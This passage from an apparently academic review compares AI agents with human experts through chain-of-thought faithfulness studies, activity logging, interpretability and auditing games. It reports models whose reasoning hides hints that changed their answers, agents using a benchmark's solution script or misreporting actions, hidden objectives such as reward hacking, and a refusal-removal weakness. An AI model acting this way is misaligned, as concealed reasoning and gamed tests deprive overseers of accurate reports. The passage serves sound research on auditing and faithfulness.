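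If investigators use only cases on which the experts agree, an agent is more likely to get them right by a shortcut. Fournier and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in script concordance tests. Questions on which the whole panel agrees distinguish experienced clinicians from beginners less well, while questions that split the panel widely mostly add noise. The most useful questions have a clear majority answer and some dissent.

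Sometimes a later test settles the diagnosis, for example when a laboratory identifies the organism causing an infection. Investigators can then score the agent and the experts against that result instead of against each other. This can show that the agent was right and the experts were wrong, but not how the agent reasoned.

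## Written reasoning and activity logs of language-model agents

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent built on one can give a reason for each action it takes. A record of the agent's actions and stated reasons seems to be what an investigator needs to compare it with an expert, but how useful the reasons are depends on how they got into the record.

In a rule-based agent like TacAir-Soar, the logged goal is a copy of the item in memory that the program's rules check before they act. If a programmer changed that item from "Achieve-Waypoint" to "Return-to-Base", the aircraft would head for home. A logged goal may therefore be badly named, but it is one the program is pursuing.

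A language model has no such item to copy. It produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it, including the question and any reasoning the model has already written. The written reasoning can therefore affect the answer, but so can anything else in the text, and the model may not write down what determined it. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what produced the action. Human experts also have to put their reasons into words, and psychologists have long disagreed about how well people can do this.

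### How well people can report their reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. In one experiment, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

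Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices by judging what would plausibly have caused them, much as an outsider would. Such an explanation can be right if the real cause is obvious. But a physician who had come to choose drugs partly by which ward a patient was in would probably not report it, because the ward doesn't seem like a reason to choose a drug.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981), one of many replies to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, calls that paper's review of earlier research selective and argues that participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters expected. It also objects to treating the similarity between participants' explanations and outsiders' guesses as evidence that participants were guessing. The explanations and guesses could also be similar because both are correct.

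Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed in 1980 that the reliability of people's reports on their own thinking depends on what they have to report and when. People can say what they are attending to at that moment, since they only have to put it into words. If they also have to explain it, they do extra thinking, which can change how they perform the task. If they report afterwards, they depend on memory, and later tests found substantial forgetting and fabrication in such accounts. Steps that no longer need attention are hard to report at all. Ericsson and Simon later maintained that people can, in some circumstances, put their thinking into words without changing its course.

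For the goal annotations in behaviour bounding, a pilot's remarks during the flight, such as "heading for the waypoint", are preferable to an explanation after landing of why they chose 30,000 feet. Even during the flight, pilots will probably leave out some goals in the tasks they have practised most. If the expert never mentions a routine fuel check and the agent logs it as a goal, the software will give the agent the worst possible rating.

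Nisbett and Wilson's findings matter more for reports of what prompted a goal than for reports of the goal itself. A pilot can know they are returning to base without knowing which of several instrument readings made them turn back.

### Planting a reason and looking for it

Researchers can know part of the reason for a language model's answer in advance by supplying it themselves. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular option. If a model answers C without the hint and A with a hint pointing to A, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint, and corrected for answers that would have changed by chance.

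In an earlier experiment cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1's acknowledged 39%. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it also depended heavily on the type of hint.

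| What the hint tells the model | Answers changed | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

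These rates affect how much an investigator can learn from reasoning that doesn't mention a hint. Suppose the investigator starts with a 50% probability that the hint determined the answer, and the model mentions 5% of the hints it doesn't use (both figures are invented). If the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, that probability falls to about 18% for a hint about unauthorised access, but only to about 40% for one about an earlier conversation.

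Young's rate of hint acknowledgement for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young's hints were more explicit, which may have made the model more likely to mention them. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a study of thirty models in which an AI system ran experiments designed mostly by a person, points to another cause: the choice of language model used to judge whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint. R1's rate was close to Chen and colleagues' figure when Claude 3 Opus was the judge, but much higher when the newer Claude Opus 4.8 was used.

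In one of the transcripts that divided the judges, an 87-year-old woman in hospital refused insulin, understanding that she would die without it. R1 had to choose the next step. Its prompt included code that accepted only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 kept returning to option C, which was to offer insulin but let the patient refuse it. It mentioned the code several times and considered going along with it, but settled on C. R1 then answered B, and its explanation cited her lack of family and the irreversible decision without mentioning the code.

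Claude Opus 4.8 judged this faithful because the reasoning mentioned the code and the answer switched to match it, but Claude 3 Opus judged it unfaithful because the reasoning included an argument against using the code. A physician who read only the explanation beside the answer would have found no sign of what had probably produced the answer.

Young measured this gap between reasoning and answer with a rough keyword search. Words referring to the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets this as suppression, but a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

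### Newer models and less obvious hints

Anthropic had written in reports on several newer models that hint-based tests of faithful reasoning no longer worked, because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* found that all thirty models it tested, including ten Claude models, still followed some hints. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed wrong hints most often, but their reasoning rarely acknowledged this. Outsiders can see only a summary of the reasoning for the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, and that summary may have omitted a mention of the hint.

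All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 points after the study dropped questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint. When a shortcut leads an agent to the right answer, its answer matches the expert's, so this is when an investigator most needs the written reasoning to reveal the shortcut. In these tests, the reasoning was less likely to reveal it then than when the shortcut led to a wrong answer.

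*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested several kinds of misleading cue on three models answering medical questions. All three models followed a cue that simply stated an answer more than any other kind, and their responses also failed to mention that cue most often.

An agent can also pick up cues from emails, files and databases. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They added evidence of the user's views, using the same words whether it appeared in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer matched the user's views, they checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user.

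In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded such a decision less often when the evidence came through a tool than when it came in a user message. The reasoning also recorded it less often when the model had to infer the user's views from raw material, such as emails, than when a summary stated them. When the researchers told the models to explain how each source had shaped the answer, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models and widened in four.

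Some of those answers may not have been tailored. The researchers tested each question with evidence for both sides, so a model that ignored the evidence and always picked a side would agree with the user half the time. Average agreement was between 43% and 58%. The researchers reduced this problem by using only cases where the model had taken no firm position without the evidence, but in some of these the model may still not have decided to tailor its answer, so its reasoning would have had no such decision to record. If the result holds, it matters for medical agents, because they would often find a colleague's diagnosis by searching the patient's records.

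### When the answer depends on the written steps

A model's written reasoning might mention every influence on its answer and still have played no part in producing it. To test whether a model relies on what it writes, Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. Suppose a model works out a dose by multiplying 2 mg per kilogram by 30 kilograms, and someone changes the 2 to a 7. If the model still arrives at 60 mg, the altered step didn't determine the answer, but if it arrives at 210 mg, the model used the altered number.

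They tried this on three small models, testing each only on questions it had first answered correctly. The table shows how often the error led each model to a wrong answer.

| Questions | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| General knowledge | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed errors more often on questions that were harder for them. On school mathematics, Gemma usually reached the right answer regardless of how a step was altered, so the written steps seem to have had little effect on its answers.

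Jia and Mu had altered numbers in the mathematics questions and words in the others, so the type of error might have caused the difference. To check, they put false statements into the mathematics questions, and Gemma followed only 6.5% of them. When they altered numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems, it followed 64.5% of the errors. The figures for hard reasoning are less certain, because two human readers who checked a random sample found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of these cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. The readers' figure was still higher than those they found for general knowledge (15%) and mathematics (0%).

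The third model, which was specially trained in reasoning, followed fewer errors than the others on the two harder sets. Its results are less comparable because the researchers kept only its longer reasoning.

A model that reaches the right answer after a step in its reasoning is altered may have ignored the step, or may have noticed the error and corrected it in writing. In the second case, the written reasoning still contributes to the answer. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. The share of recoveries labelled as ignoring the step ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions they gave to the model that did the labelling.

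A hint that gives the answer can also make the written steps matter less. In an experiment with 100 questions, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found at least one consequential step in 58% of responses without a hint and 15% of responses with one.

Physicians who grade a model's explanations may therefore be grading text that did not produce the answer. Some of the flaws they found in GPT-4V's reasoning when its diagnosis was correct may have been in steps that did not affect the diagnosis. The written reasoning is probably more informative on cases that are hard for the model, but a case that is hard for a physician may be easy for the model. Jia and Mu also tested models far smaller than the best current ones, which may need written steps for few medical questions.

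Jia and Mu measured whether a model's written steps affect its answer. Even when they do, the test doesn't show that the steps fully describe the model's internal computation.

### Recording what the agent did

When separate software logs an agent's actions, the log doesn't depend on what the agent writes. AgentSpy (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent on an isolated virtual computer and records its requests to the operating system, including every program started, file opened and outside computer contacted. If the agent runs a script that reads twenty files, the agent's own log may list only one command, while AgentSpy records all twenty files.

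The researchers used tasks that each come with a *skill*, a folder of instructions, reference documents and scripts containing expert knowledge about that kind of problem. Automatic tests check only the result. Three models each attempted 77 tasks three times, and all three runs passed every test in 88 combinations of task and model. Two of the researchers examined these 88 and found 15 (17.0%) in which at least one run had reached the result without the skill's guidance. In 14 of the 15, the agent ignored some or all of the skill's files. In two, it used the benchmark's own solution script instead of working out the result.

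One task was to find the invented references in a bibliography. The skill recommends searching Google Scholar and PubMed for each entry, looking up every DOI (a code that identifies a publication) in the Crossref registry, and running a checking script. In one run, an agent using the model GLM-5.3-Flash worked as follows:

1. It read the skill's main instructions and listed the 27 titles, three of which looked generic.
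2. It looked at the full entries for those three and found DOIs beginning with 10.1234 and 10.5678, which looked made up.
3. It searched Crossref for titles, not DOIs. The real papers matched, but the three suspects produced only loose matches.
4. It tried Bing and DuckDuckGo, but extracted no titles from the results.
5. It ran the skill's Google Scholar script, which failed because a component was missing.
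6. It reported the three entries as invented, and passed all nine tests.

The agent was right about all three. An entry that combined a real paper's title with an invented but ordinary-looking DOI would distinguish the agent's method from the skill's. A title search would find the paper, so the entry would seem genuine, but looking up the DOI would show that it was invented.

AgentSpy's record shows that the agent contacted Crossref and that the Google Scholar script contacted nothing, but it doesn't show that the strange DOIs contributed to the decision. The researchers learned that from the agent's written reasoning. They also consulted written reasoning whenever the intent behind a run was unclear, so the 17.0% depends partly on the agents' own accounts.

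The figure also measures use of the supplied guidance, not what the models knew. A model may not need the files because it learned how to check references during training. An agent can also open a file and not use it, as this one did with much of the main instructions. No human expert did the tasks, so the study compares agents with an expert's written advice, not with an expert's behaviour.

AgentSpy can also compare runs with each other. For commands, files and contacted computers separately, it calculates what share of the activity involved each item, and then computes

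similarity = (sum of the smaller shares) / (sum of the larger shares)

Suppose one run makes 75% of its connections to Crossref and 25% to another registry, and a second run divides its connections equally. The smaller of the two runs' shares for each registry are 0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.75. The larger shares are 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25. The similarity is 0.75/1.25, or 0.6. In the bibliography task, the commands in the run described above had a similarity of 0.36 with those in each of the other two runs, while those two had a similarity of 0.67 with each other. The low scores pointed to a difference that could not be seen in the test results, because all three runs passed.

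This summary leaves out goals and the order of events, both of which Wallace's goal tree includes. Two agents could have a similarity of 1 even if one checked the references before writing its answer and the other checked them afterwards.

### Checking a stated reason against the log

Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, propose comparing an agent's written reasoning with a log of its activity. At each step, the agent writes down its intent, what it observed and what it concluded. A separate program records tool calls, commands and file changes in a log the agent can't edit. After the run, another program looks for reported actions that never took place, actions missing from the report, and details that disagree. In their example, an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its tool call had specified Ashburn.

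A check like this can establish that an action took place and what its inputs were. It can catch the Montreal error without relying on the agent's account, but it can't show whether the agent meant to search Montreal and sent the wrong call, or meant to search Ashburn and misreported it.

Even when an agent's stated reasoning matches its logged actions, it may have acted for a different reason. Vispute and Kadam describe an agent investigating why users can't connect to a database. In one run, it checks the listener, the program that accepts connections, because it is working through every layer of the system in order. In another, it checks the listener because the error message contains "TNS", a code from the database's networking software. The tool calls are identical, so if the agent gave the first reason when the second was true, the log would still fit its account. Vispute and Kadam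 acknowledge that their check doesn't settle whether stated reasoning is faithful.

*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of categories, such as planning and evaluating, for agents' written thoughts and actions. Two people who independently applied it to 20 new descriptions agreed closely on the main categories, with a kappa of 0.87. This shows that readers can label the descriptions consistently, but not that the written thoughts are accurate. An agent may still write that it is evaluating a result when it has already settled on an answer.

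The stated reason is still useful because it suggests what to test next. For the database agent, an investigator could stage a listener failure in which the error message doesn't contain "TNS". An agent that works through every layer would still check the listener, while one reacting to "TNS" might not. Similarly, if a physician says that a patient's age decided the choice of drug, the investigator can show them the same chart with a different age, mixed in with enough other charts that they don't recognise it.

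## Networks that behave alike and compute differently

Researchers can record the activity inside a neural network while it runs, and alter that activity to see what changes. They can therefore measure how much two networks with the same behaviour differ inside, and test whether an investigator learns more by looking inside than by asking further questions.

### Two networks with the same outputs

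*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two small networks. Each has four on/off units that all update at the same time. The investigator sets unit 1 and reads the output two updates later.

One network is a *feed-forward* chain, in which signals travel in only one direction. Unit 2 copies unit 1 and unit 3 copies unit 2, each correctly 69.7% of the time. Unit 3 gives the output. The other network is *recurrent*, meaning that signals can return to units they have left. Apart from random errors, each unit turns on if an odd number of the other three are on. Unit 1 is both the input and the output.

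After one update of the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 have all read the input and each other. The starting value of unit 2, for example, has reached units 3 and 4. When unit 1 combines all three at the next update, every starting value except the input counts twice and can't affect whether the total is odd. The input counts three times, so it determines whether the total is odd. The recurrent network therefore passes on its input, as the chain does. With the error rates that He and colleagues chose, the output matches the input about 58% of the time in both networks.

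No number of these trials can show which network the investigator has. But after the first update, unit 2 copies the input in the chain, while in the recurrent network it also depends on units 3 and 4. If the network is the recurrent one, it takes about 17 recordings of unit 2 on average to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour, even with a sensor that misreads one trial in ten. Recording all four units reduces this to about four trials.

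### What it costs to establish a claim

To establish a claim about how a network computes, an investigator has to rule out every mechanism that would make the claim false. The hardest one to rule out is the one whose results look most like those of the real network. He and colleagues prove that the average number of trials needed is at least

log(1/α) / D*

Here α is the permitted chance of asserting a false claim. D* is the average evidence per trial against the closest false alternative when the investigator chooses the most informative mix of trials. If D* is zero, no amount of data can establish the claim.

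Each recording of unit 2 provides about 0.172 nats of evidence against the chain. Ruling out the chain at α = 5% requires log(1/α), or about 3.0 nats, which takes about 17 trials (3.0/0.172). Ruling out every other non-recurrent network as well could take more.

The evidence in this formula is the average logarithm of the ratio in the Bayes' rule calculation, so the formula also applies to tests of behaviour. If the physician and the agent share their reasoning, then with the invented figures a discriminating case provides about 0.49 units of evidence for shared reasoning, and a routine case about 0.017. Moving from even odds to 20 to 1 would take about six discriminating cases or 180 routine ones.

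The two networks behave the same way only at a delay of two updates. After four updates, the chain retains no information about the input, while the recurrent network's output still matches the input about 51.2% of the time. An investigator could tell the networks apart by waiting longer, but would need more than 10,000 trials. He and his colleagues prove that, for any single delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network that behaves the same way at that delay.

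### Same accuracy, different circuits

He and colleagues designed that pair to make their point. To see whether ordinary training also produces such differences, they looked for what is often called a *circuit*, the smallest set of components that produces a network's answer.

One of their tasks uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary". If Mary is the repeated name instead, the answer is "John". The researchers run the model on both versions and copy the outputs of a few *attention heads* from one run into the other. Attention heads are components that move information between words. If the model then switches its answer, those heads carry the answer. A set of heads counts as sufficient if copying its outputs switches the answer more than 90% of the time.

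The table shows the size of the smallest sufficient set in 30 small recurrent networks and in ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a language model with 144 attention heads.

| Smallest sufficient set | Recurrent networks | Training runs of Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| 1 component | 0 | 2 |
| 2 components | 10 | 4 |
| 3 components | 19 | 3 |
| 4 components | 1 | 0 |
| 5 components | 0 | 1 (smallest found; at least 3) |

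The recurrent networks read six binary digits and tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, so they gave identical answers. The Pythia runs differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the training data. Their accuracy ranged from 91% to 99%, so their behaviour was similar but not identical.

Some of these size differences may be slight, because a pair of heads counts as sufficient if it works 91% of the time but not if it works 89% of the time. Others were large. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run of Pythia and on only 23.6% in another. In one run, the best head's figure fell from 93% to 29% during training while accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%.

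Estimates of circuit size can easily be wrong. When the researchers tested every candidate set on the same 100 prompts, they accepted 38% of the claims that were false by half a percentage point. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from the threshold, so a set that passes by 1 point needs about four times as many trials as a set that passes by 2 points.

Showing that a smaller circuit would not work also takes many more interventions than showing that a circuit works. In seven newer language models, He and colleagues established 220 claims that some set of a given size was sufficient, using 32 to 45,000 interventions for each. Showing that no pair of heads was sufficient took 100,000 to 300,000 interventions, because they had to rule out every pair.

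A network that uses more heads than another may still follow the same procedure, since two heads may share work that one head does in the other network. Sun and Toneva (2026) tested directly for differences in procedure in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10, and made 100 networks for each. Four procedures sort the list, and two count and look for duplicates. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate.

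The method creates variants of a network that use the same procedure, then checks whether another network's internal activity resembles the original's as closely as the variants' does. A score of 1 means the networks are indistinguishable by this comparison. Sorting networks scored 0.43 on average when compared with each other, but 0.01 when compared with counting networks. An investigator could therefore detect that two networks use different procedures without being able to describe either one, which is a step towards a direct test of strong equivalence.

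### Equal accuracy is not equal behaviour

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of networks to read handwritten digits. The networks in each pair started with identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same mixture of all ten digits.

In 16 of the 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97% accuracy, and their accuracies differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points. Their internal representations, the patterns of activity that images produce, still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means full agreement. Mutlu let five pairs train together for five times as long, and the difference did not shrink.

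However, the two networks in a matched pair disagreed about roughly 3.1% of the images. By the end of training, each network typically misread about 1.5% of images, so the two seem to have made most of their mistakes on different images. Comparing individual answers would have revealed a difference in behaviour that the accuracy figures did not show.

Mutlu also trained a simple new classifier on each network's internal activity. With 500 examples of each digit, the two classifiers were almost equally accurate. Much of the internal difference therefore seems to lie in how the networks arranged information about digits rather than how much they had.

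### When a hidden difference matters

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied networks simple enough to analyse completely. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by one set of weights and then by another:

output = W₂W₁x

In a two-layer linear network with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, multiplying W₁ by any invertible matrix Q, and W₂ by the inverse of Q, leaves the output unchanged but alters the activity between the layers. For example, if each layer has one weight, weights of 2 and 2 multiply every input by 4, and so do weights of 0.5 and 8.

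These two versions respond differently to errors in their weights. If every weight is off by a random amount of about 0.1, an input of 1 typically gives an output that is off by 0.28 with the balanced weights and by 0.80 with the unbalanced ones. An error in the input affects both outputs equally, because both versions multiply it by 4.

Braun and colleagues prove that the networks of this type that best withstand errors in their weights must have internal representations that reflect the structure of the task. If a network doesn't need to withstand such errors, its representations can be almost arbitrary. The researchers rearranged a digit-reading network so that its activity for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing how it classified any of the training images. They also show that networks with different functions can have similar representations, so similar representations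 call for as much caution as similar behaviour.

The way a network produces its behaviour also matters if someone might tamper with it. Five language models tested by He and colleagues refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction, which is a pattern of internal activity across many units, cut refusals to 1.4% or less, a weakness that the original refusal rates alone did not reveal.

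These are all differences of implementation. They can leave every answer a system would give unchanged if nobody interferes with the system, as with Block's lookup table. But two systems that differ in underlying knowledge, like the physician and the agent with the ward rule, must act differently in some possible situation, unless another difference always cancels out the difference in knowledge.

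Behaviour can in principle reveal any difference in knowledge that affects a decision, but by Moore's theorem, no finite test is guaranteed to find it. To someone predicting what an agent will do with new patients, access to its internals is most useful if it exposes such a difference sooner than more test cases would.

### Looking for a planted objective

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant an objective or habit in a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. In a 2025 game run by Marks and colleagues, the hidden objective was a form of reward hacking, getting a high score in training without doing what the score is supposed to measure. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

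That result doesn't show how much internal access contributed, because Marks and colleagues also used techniques that don't require it, as Sheshadri and colleagues note. In one, the investigator makes the model write the user's next message, which may reveal knowledge the model was trained to hide in its own replies.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same game to an AI investigator that could chat with the model, analyse data and use tools for interpreting internal activity. The investigator succeeded 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many such investigators. These figures don't show how much each kind of access contributed either. Training data, for instance, is neither behaviour nor internal activity, but it can reveal the model's objective by showing what the developer taught it, even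 to someone who never examines the network's units.

Sheshadri and colleagues compared tools more systematically on 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator could make ten guesses about each model's behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it guessed correctly in 35.5% of investigations. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. It used a second language model to write many pieces of text for the target model to continue.

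Tools that read or altered internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to investigate. On the models with the stronger training against confession, they made the investigator slightly worse on average. This may be partly because the investigator often failed to follow up useful evidence. In one case, a tool identified internal features related to competitive programming in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

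### Recovering a hidden rule

Experiments that plant a decision rule in a model are closer to the comparison between an agent and a physician. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules, such as one that depends on three out of ten facts about a car. They trained some models to explain their rule truthfully and some to describe a false one, and gave the rest no training in explanation.

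An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions and had to predict the others. The table shows how often it was right.

| What the investigator had | No training in explanation | False explanations | Truthful explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions | 75.0% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Ten decisions and the model's explanations | 76.4% | 73.1% | 81.8% |
| Ten decisions and the best internal tool | 79.7% | 78.7% | 79.4% |

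The best tool estimates how much each fact contributed to a decision. Using it was more accurate than using the decisions alone in every column, but truthful explanations were even more useful. Most of the other internal tools made no reliable difference. Their output often reflected mainly which facts were in the question, rather than which ones the model used.

When the investigator had seen only three decisions, the best tool added about ten percentage points for the models without truthful explanations. Its advantage shrank as the number of decisions grew, so internal access partly substituted for more test cases and would be most valuable where cases are scarce. Internal access was also better for identifying which facts mattered than for recovering the exact rule. For the most complex rules, which used four facts, every method was right only about 60% of the time.

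Tools that look inside a model may seem to work better on planted behaviours than they would on ordinary ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviours that no one had planted. In one example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 attempts. The researchers therefore established, without looking inside the model, that the names had misled it.

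Karvonen and colleagues then asked an AI predictor which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity did not improve the predictions. They suggest that a planted behaviour is easier to spot because it often appears in the model's activity as a concept that is absent from the prompt. In the Gemma example, "max" and "min" were already in the prompt. A tool could detect those names and the wrong range without showing that one caused the other.

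The study did not let the predictor alter the model's activity, since that would have come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. The findings are therefore not evidence against interventions like those of He and colleagues. Internal tools could also be more valuable when no outside test is available. For example, an agent might behave well because it has worked out that it is being tested, and investigators may have no test that it would certainly mistake for real work.

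### What a partial recording leaves out

Even recordings from inside a network can miss a difference. He and colleagues analysed recurrent networks like their first example, with some units unrecorded. Two unrecorded units might be correct 90% and 70% of the time in one network, and 82% and 75% of the time in another. Recordings of the remaining units would be statistically identical for both networks, however long the recordings ran. Setting one unrecorded unit to a known value would distinguish the networks, but the investigator would need to know that the unit existed and be able to reach it.

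Investigators can't study a human expert's internals as closely as a network's. They can't record every neuron a physician uses to choose a drug, or copy activity from one diagnosis into another to see whether the choice changes. As He and colleagues point out, each trial of an experiment that disturbs a living brain's circuits uses up an animal, whereas a trial on a network takes only another run of a program.

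Investigators can still use what they learn about the agent's internals to design a comparison with the expert. If altering the activity that represents the ward changes the agent's choice of drug, they can give both the agent and the physician charts that differ only in the ward, though their evidence about the physician would still come from behaviour.
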